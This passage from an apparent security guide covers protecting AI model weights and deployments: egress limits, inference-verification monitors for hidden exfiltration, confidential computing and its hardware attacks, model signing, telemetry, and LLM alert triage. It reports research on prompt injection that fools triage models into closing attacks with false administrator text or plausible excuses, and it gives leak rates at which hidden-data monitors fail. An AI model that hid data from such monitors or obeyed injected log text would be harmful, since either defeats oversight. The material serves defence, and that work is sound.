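
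Image and video services need looser limits on outbound data than text services. A service that produces a million 1 MB images a day sends out a terabyte, and a limit that allows this would also let someone steal the text model's weights in a day. The image and text models should therefore run on separate machines.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 GB, usually with some loss of model quality.

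| Storage per parameter | Size of a trillion parameters | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 MB a second | Time at 40 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days | 50 days |
| 1 byte | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days | 25 days |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 5.8 days | 12.5 days |

The laboratory should plan for theft of the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. Compression can also help the defender, because ordinary text shrinks far more than weights do. If the service compresses its answers to a quarter of their size, it needs to send customers only 10 GB a day. With outbound data limited to about that amount, a thief would need about 100 days to extract the 1 TB file.

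### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has published more than most laboratories about limits of this kind. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before someone noticed. It did not publish the actual limits, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for its models.

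Anthropic reported that setting limits on outbound data soon made unusual transfers easier to detect, largely regardless of how strict the limits were, because its engineers first had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. The company also said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and it regarded the limits as preparation for that.

Anthropic's two-party control requires an employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic listed these measures among more than 100 new controls, and said that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

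Anthropic says these protections guard against criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to systems that handle the weights. They do not extend to state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or to insiders who have or can request access to those systems. Two-party control makes theft harder for such insiders, but Anthropic does not claim it would stop them.

### Checking the model's answers

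An intruder who controls an inference server can hide data in the ordinary-looking text that the server has to send out. A volume limit doesn't distinguish these answers from honest ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating a random sample of answers on a second, isolated server. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the operator records the seed with each prompt and answer, the second server can calculate which tokens an honest server should have chosen.

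Uncompromised servers don't always produce the same output, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The method therefore estimates how probable each token is, given this ordinary variation, and flags the improbable ones. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because a server can process a finished answer all at once.

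Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, they estimate that with checking, a thief who avoids detection could extract data at less than 0.5 per cent of the rate otherwise possible, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. A thief who could otherwise copy a 1 TB model in a day would need more than 200 days. Theft through the text service described above would take more than 5,000 days, or about 14 years, instead of 25 days.

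The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its introduction as 0.01 per cent. A laboratory that rechecks 100 million tokens a day would get up to a million false alarms at the first rate and about 10,000 at the second, too many in either case for people to investigate one by one.

The follow-up *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem by combining weak evidence from many answers. The paper first tests the earlier detector on four models, raising an alarm at the first token the detector classes as dangerous. Used this way, the detector missed one kind of attack every time and raised an alarm on nearly every stream of 250 normal answers. The test is harsh, because the earlier work left operators to decide how to combine results over time, but it shows that operators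 shouldn't raise an alarm because of a single flagged token.

The new monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that 5 per cent of normal answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to be a likely cause. At the monitor's strongest setting, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. For normal traffic, the average multiplier is then

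0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.

The score therefore does not tend to grow while the server is honest, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for error in estimating the normal rate, which makes the total risk of a false alarm at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

In all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, the monitor caught the attack that the earlier detector had missed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream that leaked 0.0258 hidden bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.0304 bits per token, because that model's normal answers vary more.

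At a leak rate of 0.0304 bits per token, a service producing 10 billion tokens a day would leak 38 MB a day, so leaking 1 TB would take about 72 years. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens. The data key that decrypts the weight file may be that small, so a thief who extracts it and copies an encrypted backup can decrypt the whole model. The inference server should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights.

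Both methods depend on the intruder not having reached the second server or the logs, and having no other way to get the weights out. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the intruder can't predict which answers the operator will recheck. The newer monitor's guarantee holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the operator measured normal behaviour, so a laboratory that updates its software every week would have to repeat the measurement after each update. Neither group tested a model with close to a trillion parameters.

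### One request under confidential computing

Everything so far assumes that the laboratory can trust whoever controls the machine. On a rented server, the cloud company's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and could normally read what runs inside them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's server version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to its GPUs.

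Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient record to an AI laboratory's secret model on a rented server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. The laboratory must be willing to release its weights to that server, and the hospital must be willing to send it the record. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software is running, lets both check the server before they send anything.

1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement.
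2. The virtual machine asks each GPU for a signed report and checks that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement. A certificate from Intel confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor.
4. The laboratory's key service checks the certificates, the signatures and the measurement. If the measurement matches software that the laboratory has approved, the service releases the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
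5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.
6. The hospital's software checks the reports in the same way, then encrypts the patient record so that only this virtual machine can read it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the record, runs the model and encrypts the summary before sending it back.

The first five steps happen when the server starts, and the last two when a request arrives. The steps show which software is running, but that software can still have flaws. If the inference server has one of the faults described earlier, a malicious prompt can exploit it inside the protected memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, also distinguishes protecting the environment from protecting the program in it.

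Sources disagree about whether model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. *CloakLM* (2026) says the hardware controls who can read this memory but stores the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. *CloakLM* gives a technical reason for its claim, whereas Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and took the security for granted. Operators should plan on the weights being readable to anyone who gets past the access control.

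Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in use since 2024, applies similar ideas to requests that an iPhone can't handle alone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Before sending anything, the phone checks that the server's software matches a version in a public log, then encrypts the request for that server. Apple says that the servers delete the request after answering and give administrators no remote login for reading users' data. It also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The design mainly protects users' data from Apple, but the same restrictions make weights harder to steal because administrators can't log in to copy them.

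### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model down mainly by encrypting the traffic between processors, while the calculations take about as long as before. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the same model with and without protection on a single rented H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. With protection, the first token took 21.8 per cent longer to arrive from Mistral-7B and 27.8 per cent longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent respectively. The paper reports these drops as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the protected throughput instead of the normal throughput.

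Asad and Grunseid found much smaller performance losses on NVIDIA's newer B200, provided the software suited the hardware. In confidential mode, each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a badly arranged program may send hundreds per token. Grouping the instructions removes most of this delay.

| Hardware and use | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
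| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The two B200 results for a single GPU suggest that tuning matters more than chip generation. A service that needs 100 servers without protection would need 118 at a 15 per cent loss and 104 at 3 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they report that NVIDIA independently reached a similar result. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

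### Attacks on protected memory

A cloud company that can't read a virtual machine's memory through software can still attack it through physical access to the server. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a server's memory and its main board. The first two worked on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the current type. The equipment is cheap, and KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, put the cost of its device at less than 50 euros. TEE.fail also requires control of the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a dishonest cloud company would already have that.

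The attacks work because the processors, to save time, always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which leaves patterns visible. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that only new hardware can fix this, and thinks a robust fix is unrealistic in 2026.

Leaked signing keys cause the most widespread damage. The TEE.fail researchers extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which an attacker can do on a machine he owns. He can then forge a report for step 4 above and request the data key from the laboratory's key service without physical access to its data centre. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also undermine NVIDIA's protection, allowing a model to run on an unprotected GPU while the checks still pass.

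Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left its earlier position unchanged. AMD said it planned no mitigations, both in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its notice on the technique that Battering RAM uses. AMD does sometimes fix attacks that it doesn't promise to stop. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, the first from December 2025, for another attack that needs physical access.

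The makers' position is consistent, since their documents had already excluded these attacks. But customers get less protection than many of them probably expect. As *AMD SEV-SNP* explains, a customer who doesn't trust the hosting company's software still has to trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware. A laboratory worried about a state bribing a technician therefore still needs guards, cameras and locked cabinets.

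The laboratory can reject forged attestation reports from outside machines by accepting only reports from processors on its own list. Every major design gives each processor a unique identifier. Sakurai, who works for a company with a confidential computing laboratory, proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine sign a certificate containing that identifier. The key service then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. In his tests on Intel hardware, this added about 5 milliseconds to each check. The method doesn't help if an attacker can open the organisation's own machines, but it adds so little delay that a laboratory that already has an inventory of its servers has little reason to skip it.

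Some newer attacks need no physical access, so chipmakers can't dismiss them for requiring it. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack published in 2026 that lets a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the secret behind AMD's signing keys from one generation of its server processors. On Intel machines, TDXRay, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), infers some of a program's secrets from how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel replied in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its advice on writing programs that handle secrets.

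Given this record, the laboratory should add confidential computing to its other barriers without relaxing them. Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for an ordinary administrator or a criminal who has broken into the hypervisor. The laboratory should have its key service refuse machines with outdated firmware, and stop trusting processor models with unfixed flaws. It should also keep the outbound limits, which work even if the memory protection fails.

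### Fingerprints, signatures and checks at loading

Someone who wants to alter a model needs to change only a small part of it, so volume limits don't prevent tampering. The basic defence is to compare the file's fingerprint with the expected one, as the hospital's staff did when they downloaded their model. Changing a single bit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the expected fingerprint. If an attacker replaces both the model file and the fingerprint beside it on a download page, the two will match and the staff won't detect the change.

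A digital signature lets users detect tampering with a model's files. The developer signs a file's fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A large model usually consists of many files, so the developer signs a list of all their fingerprints. The list should include the settings, the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens) and the template that arranges the conversation for the model. An attacker who adds an instruction to the template can affect every answer without changing the weights.

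The inference server should check the signature and fingerprints each time it loads the model, and refuse to start if any check fails. Checking 1 TB at 5 GB a second adds 200 seconds to startup, or less if several processors share the work. The server has to check the same copy that it loads, because if it checks a file on a shared disk and then reads the file again to load it, an attacker could replace the file in between.

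The NSA guidance also recommends keeping an encrypted copy of each release, with its fingerprint, where nobody can alter it. If a model turns out to be bad, the operator can go back to a known good version. The fingerprints and encryption keys belong in a separate vault, so that one break-in doesn't give an attacker both the keys and the encrypted models.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. An attacker who steals the key can sign an altered model, as in Sharma and Sedai's example. Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module and requiring two people to approve each signature makes this harder. The signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone planted harmful behaviour during training, the developer may sign the model without knowing it, so the operator still has to test the model before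 using it.

Old versions of a model keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could replace a corrected model with an earlier, flawed one and the signature check would still pass. The server should therefore consult a list that the attacker can't edit to find the exact version it is supposed to run.

Checking a weight file does not prove which model is answering customers. Attestation can help, but the processor normally measures only the software loaded at startup. The weights load later, so the approved software has to compute their fingerprint and include it in a signed report. An intruder might still alter the weights in memory after that. Rerunning a sample of prompts on a second server and comparing the answers can catch this, because an altered model will eventually choose different tokens.

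### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the hospital can leave out the hardware module, the outbound limits designed for terabyte files and the rechecking of answers for hidden weights. It still needs its other measures, because a year of short patient summaries could easily fit into a transfer that takes seconds. Any weights it has trained further on patient notes need the same encryption and restricted access as the notes.

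Preventing tampering matters as much for an open model as for a secret one, and attackers have more chances to tamper with an open one. Anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name, and the file may pass through several websites and colleagues before it reaches, for example, a hospital that plans to use it. The NSA and its partners advise inspecting such a model in a secure development area before running it on the organisation's main network. The hospital should download the model from the developer's own account and check its signature. If there is no signature, it should compare the file's hash with one obtained from a second source.

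It should then pin the model as it would a software package, by keeping its own read-only copy and having every server load that copy. Otherwise, if an attacker took over the developer's account and uploaded a replacement, a server could install it. Doctors would probably not notice if the new model left one drug allergy in a hundred out of its summaries.

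## Monitoring a running deployment for signs of compromise

Hospital staff could use an AI assistant for months without noticing that an intruder was copying keys from its gateway. Security teams look for intruders in telemetry, the records that systems keep of processes, network connections, logins and requests. They decide what to record, write rules that raise alerts, and make sure someone reads the alerts in time to act. An AI deployment needs the same telemetry as other servers, plus records of model requests, spending, accelerator use and the model files that each server loads.

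### What to record and how long to keep it

| Layer | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and permissions | Successful and failed logins, new accounts and keys, changes of role | An administrator's session on an unfamiliar machine |
| Processes and files | Each program that starts, the program that started it, its account, changes to application files | A gateway starting a command shell |
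| Network | Destinations, volumes, domain name lookups | An upload to an address the server has never used |
| Orchestration and cloud account | Requests for secrets, new workloads with high privileges, configuration changes | A stolen token listing every secret in the cluster |
| Gateway | Time, virtual key, user, model, token counts, errors | One team's key trying dozens of models |
| Spending | Cost per key and per hour, the provider's own usage figures | Use of a provider key outside the gateway |
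| Accelerators and ordinary processors | Load, memory use, the program responsible | Heavy work at a time with no requests |
| Models | Version and fingerprint at every load | A replaced or outdated model file |

An intrusion usually leaves traces in several of these layers. When someone steals a credential, the theft leaves traces on the machine that held it, while the credential's use shows up in the service that accepts it. The security software company Elastic therefore recommends combining records from each machine with the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud account. To match these records, machines need synchronised clocks, and the gateway should give every request an identifier that later services also log.

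A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs in one place and runs detection rules on them. A team that can't collect every log at once can start with *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance that several governments published in 2025, which has separate advice for cloud services, containers, databases and Linux machines. For cloud accounts, Alston Privacy, a legal blog, highlights earlier joint guidance on logging administrative changes, calls to the cloud's programming interfaces, and operations that create or reconfigure services.

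Ten million events a day at 1 KB each take up 10 GB a day, or about 3.7 TB a year. Storing that much is cheap, but keeping it all quickly searchable costs more. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives the US federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs. CISA also warns against making the SIEM the only lasting copy, because it may discard details as it processes events.

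Keeping records for a year is sometimes not enough. Organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, according to the security company Blumira's summary of 2024 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The hospital could keep its smallest and most useful records, such as logins, new keys and model fingerprints, for two years and delete bulky network records after one.

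Intruders often alter or delete the logs on a machine they control. The main defence is to send each record to a separate central store within seconds, using an account that can add records but can't change them. In its logging standard for state agencies, the Western Australian Government asks for evidence that a system's administrators can't alter or delete its protected logs. It also requires alerts about log collection itself, so that staff notice when a machine stops sending logs.

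Cryptography can expose changes to older log entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a type of system in which the machine and an auditor start with the same secret. The machine uses the secret to compute a short tag for each log entry, then immediately replaces the secret with a new one derived from it. An intruder who arrives later finds only the current secret, so he can't compute valid tags for earlier entries, but he can write false new entries with valid tags. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that no such system can guarantee the truth of what a machine records after an intruder fully controls it. Investigators then have to rely on records from elsewhere, such as the network equipment and the cloud account.

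### Intruders, odd models and abusive customers

If the hospital's AI bill triples overnight, the cause could be a stolen virtual key, a stolen provider key, or a faulty agent repeating the same request. The team can start by comparing the provider's usage figures with the gateway's. If the provider has billed for 5 million tokens and the gateway recorded only 2 million, someone is probably using the provider key and bypassing the gateway. If the figures match, the team can use the gateway's records to find which virtual key accounts for the increase.

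Odd answers from a model usually have an innocent cause, such as a software update, a changed setting or a bad document in the retrieval database. Staff can rule out tampering by running the fingerprint check and rerunning the sample prompts described earlier. If the files match but the running server answers differently, staff should look for changes in the server's software and memory.

Misuse by customers appears mainly in the gateway's records, where individual requests may look harmless. The internet-monitoring company GreyNoise ran decoy Ollama servers and saw two addresses test more than 73 models in eleven days, starting on 28 December 2025. Their most common prompt was "hi", which they sent 32,716 times. A useful rule would raise an alert when one address or key tries many models within a few minutes, rather than when a prompt contains "hi".

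Signs of compromise appear in a machine's processes, files and network connections, regardless of the model's output. Misuse can also lead to compromise, because text from a customer may cause an agent to run a command on its server, so the team that investigates abusive prompts also needs access to the process records.

### The intrusions Microsoft investigated

Microsoft's August 2026 account of the LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra intrusions contains enough detail to turn most stages into detection rules.

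Microsoft has high confidence that the LiteLLM attackers probably came in through the exposed gateway. The evidence fits a combination of CVE-2026-42271, which lets a user run commands through a feature for testing MCP servers, and CVE-2026-48710, which can let an outsider bypass the login. Telemetry showed the gateway process starting Python, which searched the gateway's environment variables for keys and passwords and sent them out. The program could send the data with any of three tools, in case one was missing or blocked. The attackers then used the stolen database connection details to copy model settings and virtual keys.

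The attackers also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed competing miners, and added an SSH key to a service account so they could return. The miner ran on the server's CPU, so a team that watched only accelerator load would have missed it.

In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers used the exposed application but low confidence about which flaw they used, if any. The affected code ran inside the server's own process, and telemetry from the machine couldn't show exactly where the attackers' code had entered. There was a warning several days before the break-in, when the server fetched an address supplied by an outsider, at a service that records incoming connections. Attackers use such callbacks to confirm that they can make a server contact other machines. The probe started no new process, so a rule about processes would have missed it, but a record of domain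 lookups could have caught it.

The attackers later changed RAGFlow's startup files so that their key-copying code loaded with the service. The code sent them each key, along with the model's name and the provider's address. Telemetry showed no cryptocurrency miner, so checking the processor load or the electricity bill would not have revealed the attack.

In the Kestra case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers probably exploited the login flaw CVE-2026-49869, though its summary of the cases is more cautious about this. The attackers created a workflow that started a shell, read the settings of other containers and installed a miner. Later they collected more data and stored it through Kestra's own interface, which left fewer files for investigators to find. Kestra's audit log is important because someone watching only files can mistake an attacker's activity inside Kestra for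 normal work.

| Stage | Rule in words | Harmless activity that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A retrieval server looks up a domain known for callbacks | An authorised security test |
| Theft from the gateway | The gateway starts a shell, Python or a download tool, which then reads the gateway's secrets | An administrator fixing a fault |
| Theft from the database | A program other than the gateway reads the tables of models and virtual keys | A backup or upgrade |
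| Key interception | RAGFlow's startup files change outside a planned release | An emergency repair |
| Abuse of workflows | A workflow that nobody approved starts a shell and opens the container software's control channel | A new maintenance job |
| Disguise | A program in a temporary folder runs under the name of a system service | A badly written installer |
| Mining | A server gains permission to change low-level processor settings, then contacts an unknown address | Performance testing |
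| Return access | A service account receives a new SSH key | Planned maintenance |

Detection rules have to fit what each program normally does. A gateway rarely needs to start a shell, so even one shell start deserves attention. Kestra starts shells for many legitimate jobs, so its rule also checks whether anyone approved the workflow and whether the shell opened the container software's control channel.

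Microsoft advises first investigating matches that combine several signs, because a match on a single sign may be ordinary administration. It also published the attackers' addresses and file fingerprints, which are useful for checking old logs. Attackers can easily change both, so rules about behaviour should last longer. Elastic notes that an intruder who keeps moving the control channel between public websites may leave no stable address to block.

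### Attacks on decoy AI services

For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz ran decoys that imitated AI software, including LiteLLM, Ollama, the database ChromaDB, and the agent-building tools Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. Wiz published no totals for decoys, sessions or attackers, so the study shows which techniques are in use but not how common they are.

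Some of the attackers Wiz described exploited the same LiteLLM testing feature as those in Microsoft's case. They installed a cryptocurrency miner and deleted its folder while it was still running. A later disk scan might find nothing, so monitoring has to record programs as they start. Other attackers used a different flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which made the gateway accept any token, even a single letter. To detect this, monitoring should raise an alert when the gateway accepts a request whose token isn't in its list of issued keys.

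Wiz also saw attackers send prompts intended to make an agent run a command. The command looked up a domain containing an identifier for the target, so the attackers could tell it had worked even though the reply looked normal. On LiteLLM, attackers copied the master key from the gateway's memory. On Langflow, one attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder for Anthropic's Claude Code.

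Wiz recommends monitoring which program starts which, because this can reveal a break-in however the attacker got in. That advice fits most of the cases, but such monitoring would not have caught the first RAGFlow probe. It might also have missed the code that later intercepted keys, because that code ran inside the normal service.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers on cloud and university networks for 84 days. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses. Most were automated searches for servers and models, but some were attempts to install cryptocurrency miners, reach internal addresses or misuse an agent's tools.

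Such totals can depend on very few attackers. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and the two addresses testing models produced 80,469 of them, or 88 per cent. GreyNoise also thinks security researchers were probably behind another campaign in its data. An operator can use these studies to choose which behaviour to look for, but it needs its own logs to estimate how many alerts a rule will raise.

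### Why good detectors raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a deployment produces 10 million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious events finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in fifty is real. At ten minutes an alert, checking them all would take about 170 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people.

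When attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate on ordinary events produces many more alerts than the attacks do, a difficulty called the base-rate problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate therefore limits how useful a detector can be.

The team can reduce the false alarms by requiring a second signal. If this signal catches 80 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and the two are independent, then

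0.8 × 18 ≈ 14 true alerts, and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 false ones.

Checking 24 alerts takes four hours. The team has lost about 4 of the 18 true alerts, but the loss may matter little if several of the 20 events belong to the same intrusion, because one alert can be enough to start an investigation.

The two signals may not be independent, because a software upgrade can make a gateway both start a shell and contact a new address. If upgrades and similar work cause the second signal to flag 30 per cent of the first signal's false alarms, 300 of them remain.

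| Detector | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Both signals, independent | 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Both signals, with 30% overlap in false alarms | 14 | 300 | 5% |

Overlap among the missed attacks has a much smaller effect. The first signal misses 2 malicious events and the second misses 4, so together they catch between 14 and 16, while the number of false alarms could range from zero to 1,000. A team should therefore measure how much the false alarms overlap on its own ordinary days before relying on a pair of signals, and choose signals whose false alarms have different causes. Excluding planned upgrades also helps, provided the exclusion covers only the expected programs and addresses, because an intruder may act during an upgrade.

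Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested more elaborate combinations in a simulated company with 200 staff and 415,040 events a day. Simple rules found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, simple rules found no attacks, while a method that gave less weight to frequently triggered rules found 49 per cent.

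Canale's weighting formula divides a signal's strength by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires each day. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The system then combines the weights of signals about the same person, machine or program. Two weights of 0.67 give a risk of 1 − 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.89, while two of 0.08 give 0.15. The combined risk calculation treats the signals as independent, so two signals with the same innocent cause can produce a misleadingly high risk.

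When Canale let risk spread along the links between accounts, machines and programs in the simulation, the share of attacks across several systems that were found within the limit rose from 62 to 81 per cent. These are best-case figures because the simulation had complete logs and accurate ownership records. On real login records from a US laboratory, Canale's methods found the testers' simulated attacks within the limit only once.

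AI agents present the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that scored a respectable 0.879 out of 1 on a common measure of ranking. But when 2 per cent of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged difficult but harmless runs more than three times as often as ordinary harmless runs, so a team whose agents do unusual work can expect more false alarms.

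### Using language models to sort alerts

Security teams may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and published estimates of how many are false range from about 40 to 99 per cent, according to *CORTEX* (2025). Many teams therefore want a language model to sort them. A typical system collects the events behind an alert and adds facts about the people and machines involved, such as whether an engineer was on call. Some systems also let the model search the logs for more evidence. The model then returns a verdict, a confidence level and the events that support its answer. The system closes the alert or sends it to an analyst, depending on its rules.

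The method can work well. Hugging Face's first sign of its July 2026 intrusion came from a system of this kind. Test results vary greatly, though, and overall accuracy can obscure missed attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 97.1 per cent of a set of 30 false alarms and five real attacks, but missed one of the five attacks. On a larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms. In these tests, the models received the relevant evidence with each alert.

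Models did much worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five agent designs 1,247 alerts and access to the surrounding logs. Every design missed at least 40.4 per cent of the 225 attack alerts. When their searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts, though an empty search may only mean the model looked at the wrong machine or hour. In one design, asking the model to review its own decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

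Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to send it to an analyst. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. But the test was less varied than its size suggests. Two web server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a team could have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts by passing on every alert from those two rules. AIDA's improvement over the other designs is still large, but tests on more varied attacks would be more convincing.

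In Canale's simulation, a model on its own removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms it saw, but left between 31 and 44 per cent of the detected attacks without any alert. In a safer version, a fixed policy first sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated high confidence. Of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated periods, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. With Gemini 4, the other 25 also reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

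The same system missed four attacks in three new simulations. Its detection rules also caught only 17 per cent of attacks of types that weren't used to tune them, and a model can't sort an alert that no rule has raised. The confidence requirement can also fail. Some of the small models Canale trained for this job gave every alert the same confidence, 0.9, so the threshold made no difference.

Attackers can also write text that the model will read, because they choose the web addresses they request, the usernames they try and many other details that end up in logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added misleading text to simulated attack logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. Commands to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but text falsely attributed to a security administrator did so 68 per cent of the time.

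Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data reduced that figure to 15 per cent. Summaries were easier to manipulate. Attack text that imitated the end of the log and a harmless verdict succeeded against 96 per cent of summaries without defences and 38 per cent with the strictest output format. These results come from one small, older model and artificial logs, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

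Canale found a similar weakness in newer models. An attacker who could see the verdict and try again usually succeeded with a plausible excuse, such as an urgent repair approved by the engineering team. Within eight attempts, these excuses made a small Gemini model close 56 per cent of the attack cases it had previously kept open. Gemini 4 was harder to fool but still closed 17 per cent after one attempt. Warning a model not to follow instructions doesn't solve this, because the excuses don't contain instructions.

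A team can check these claims against sources the attacker can't write to, such as the list of approved repairs. It should show analysts the original records beside any summary, and never let a model close an alert because a search found nothing. Systems where a model writes programs to search the logs need more care. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) suggests having a person review those programs before they run on important sources, and repeating the search to see whether the results agree.

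### Logging prompts and keeping them confidential

The NSA and its partners recommend logging prompts, but these logs would hold patients' details. Some customers forbid them through a zero-retention contract, under which the operator agrees not to keep prompts or answers after it has replied. These contracts differ in the exceptions they allow, for example for suspected abuse, so the security team has to read the contract before it sets up any logging. Crash reports and error messages may contain a customer's text, so keeping them can breach the contract by accident.

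Most of the detection rules drawn from Microsoft's cases rely on processes, files, network connections and database access rather than prompts. Wiz didn't have the text of the prompts aimed at its agents and had to guess what they said, but the processes and domain lookups revealed the attack. Without access to the prompts, an operator can often detect an intrusion but may not be able to explain how an agent was misled or which customers' data appeared in its answers.

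The operator has several ways to compromise:

- It can keep details about each request without its text, including the time, key, model, length and cost. These records support most rules about stolen keys. They may still identify a patient if an application puts a name in a file title or web address, so developers have to keep such details out.
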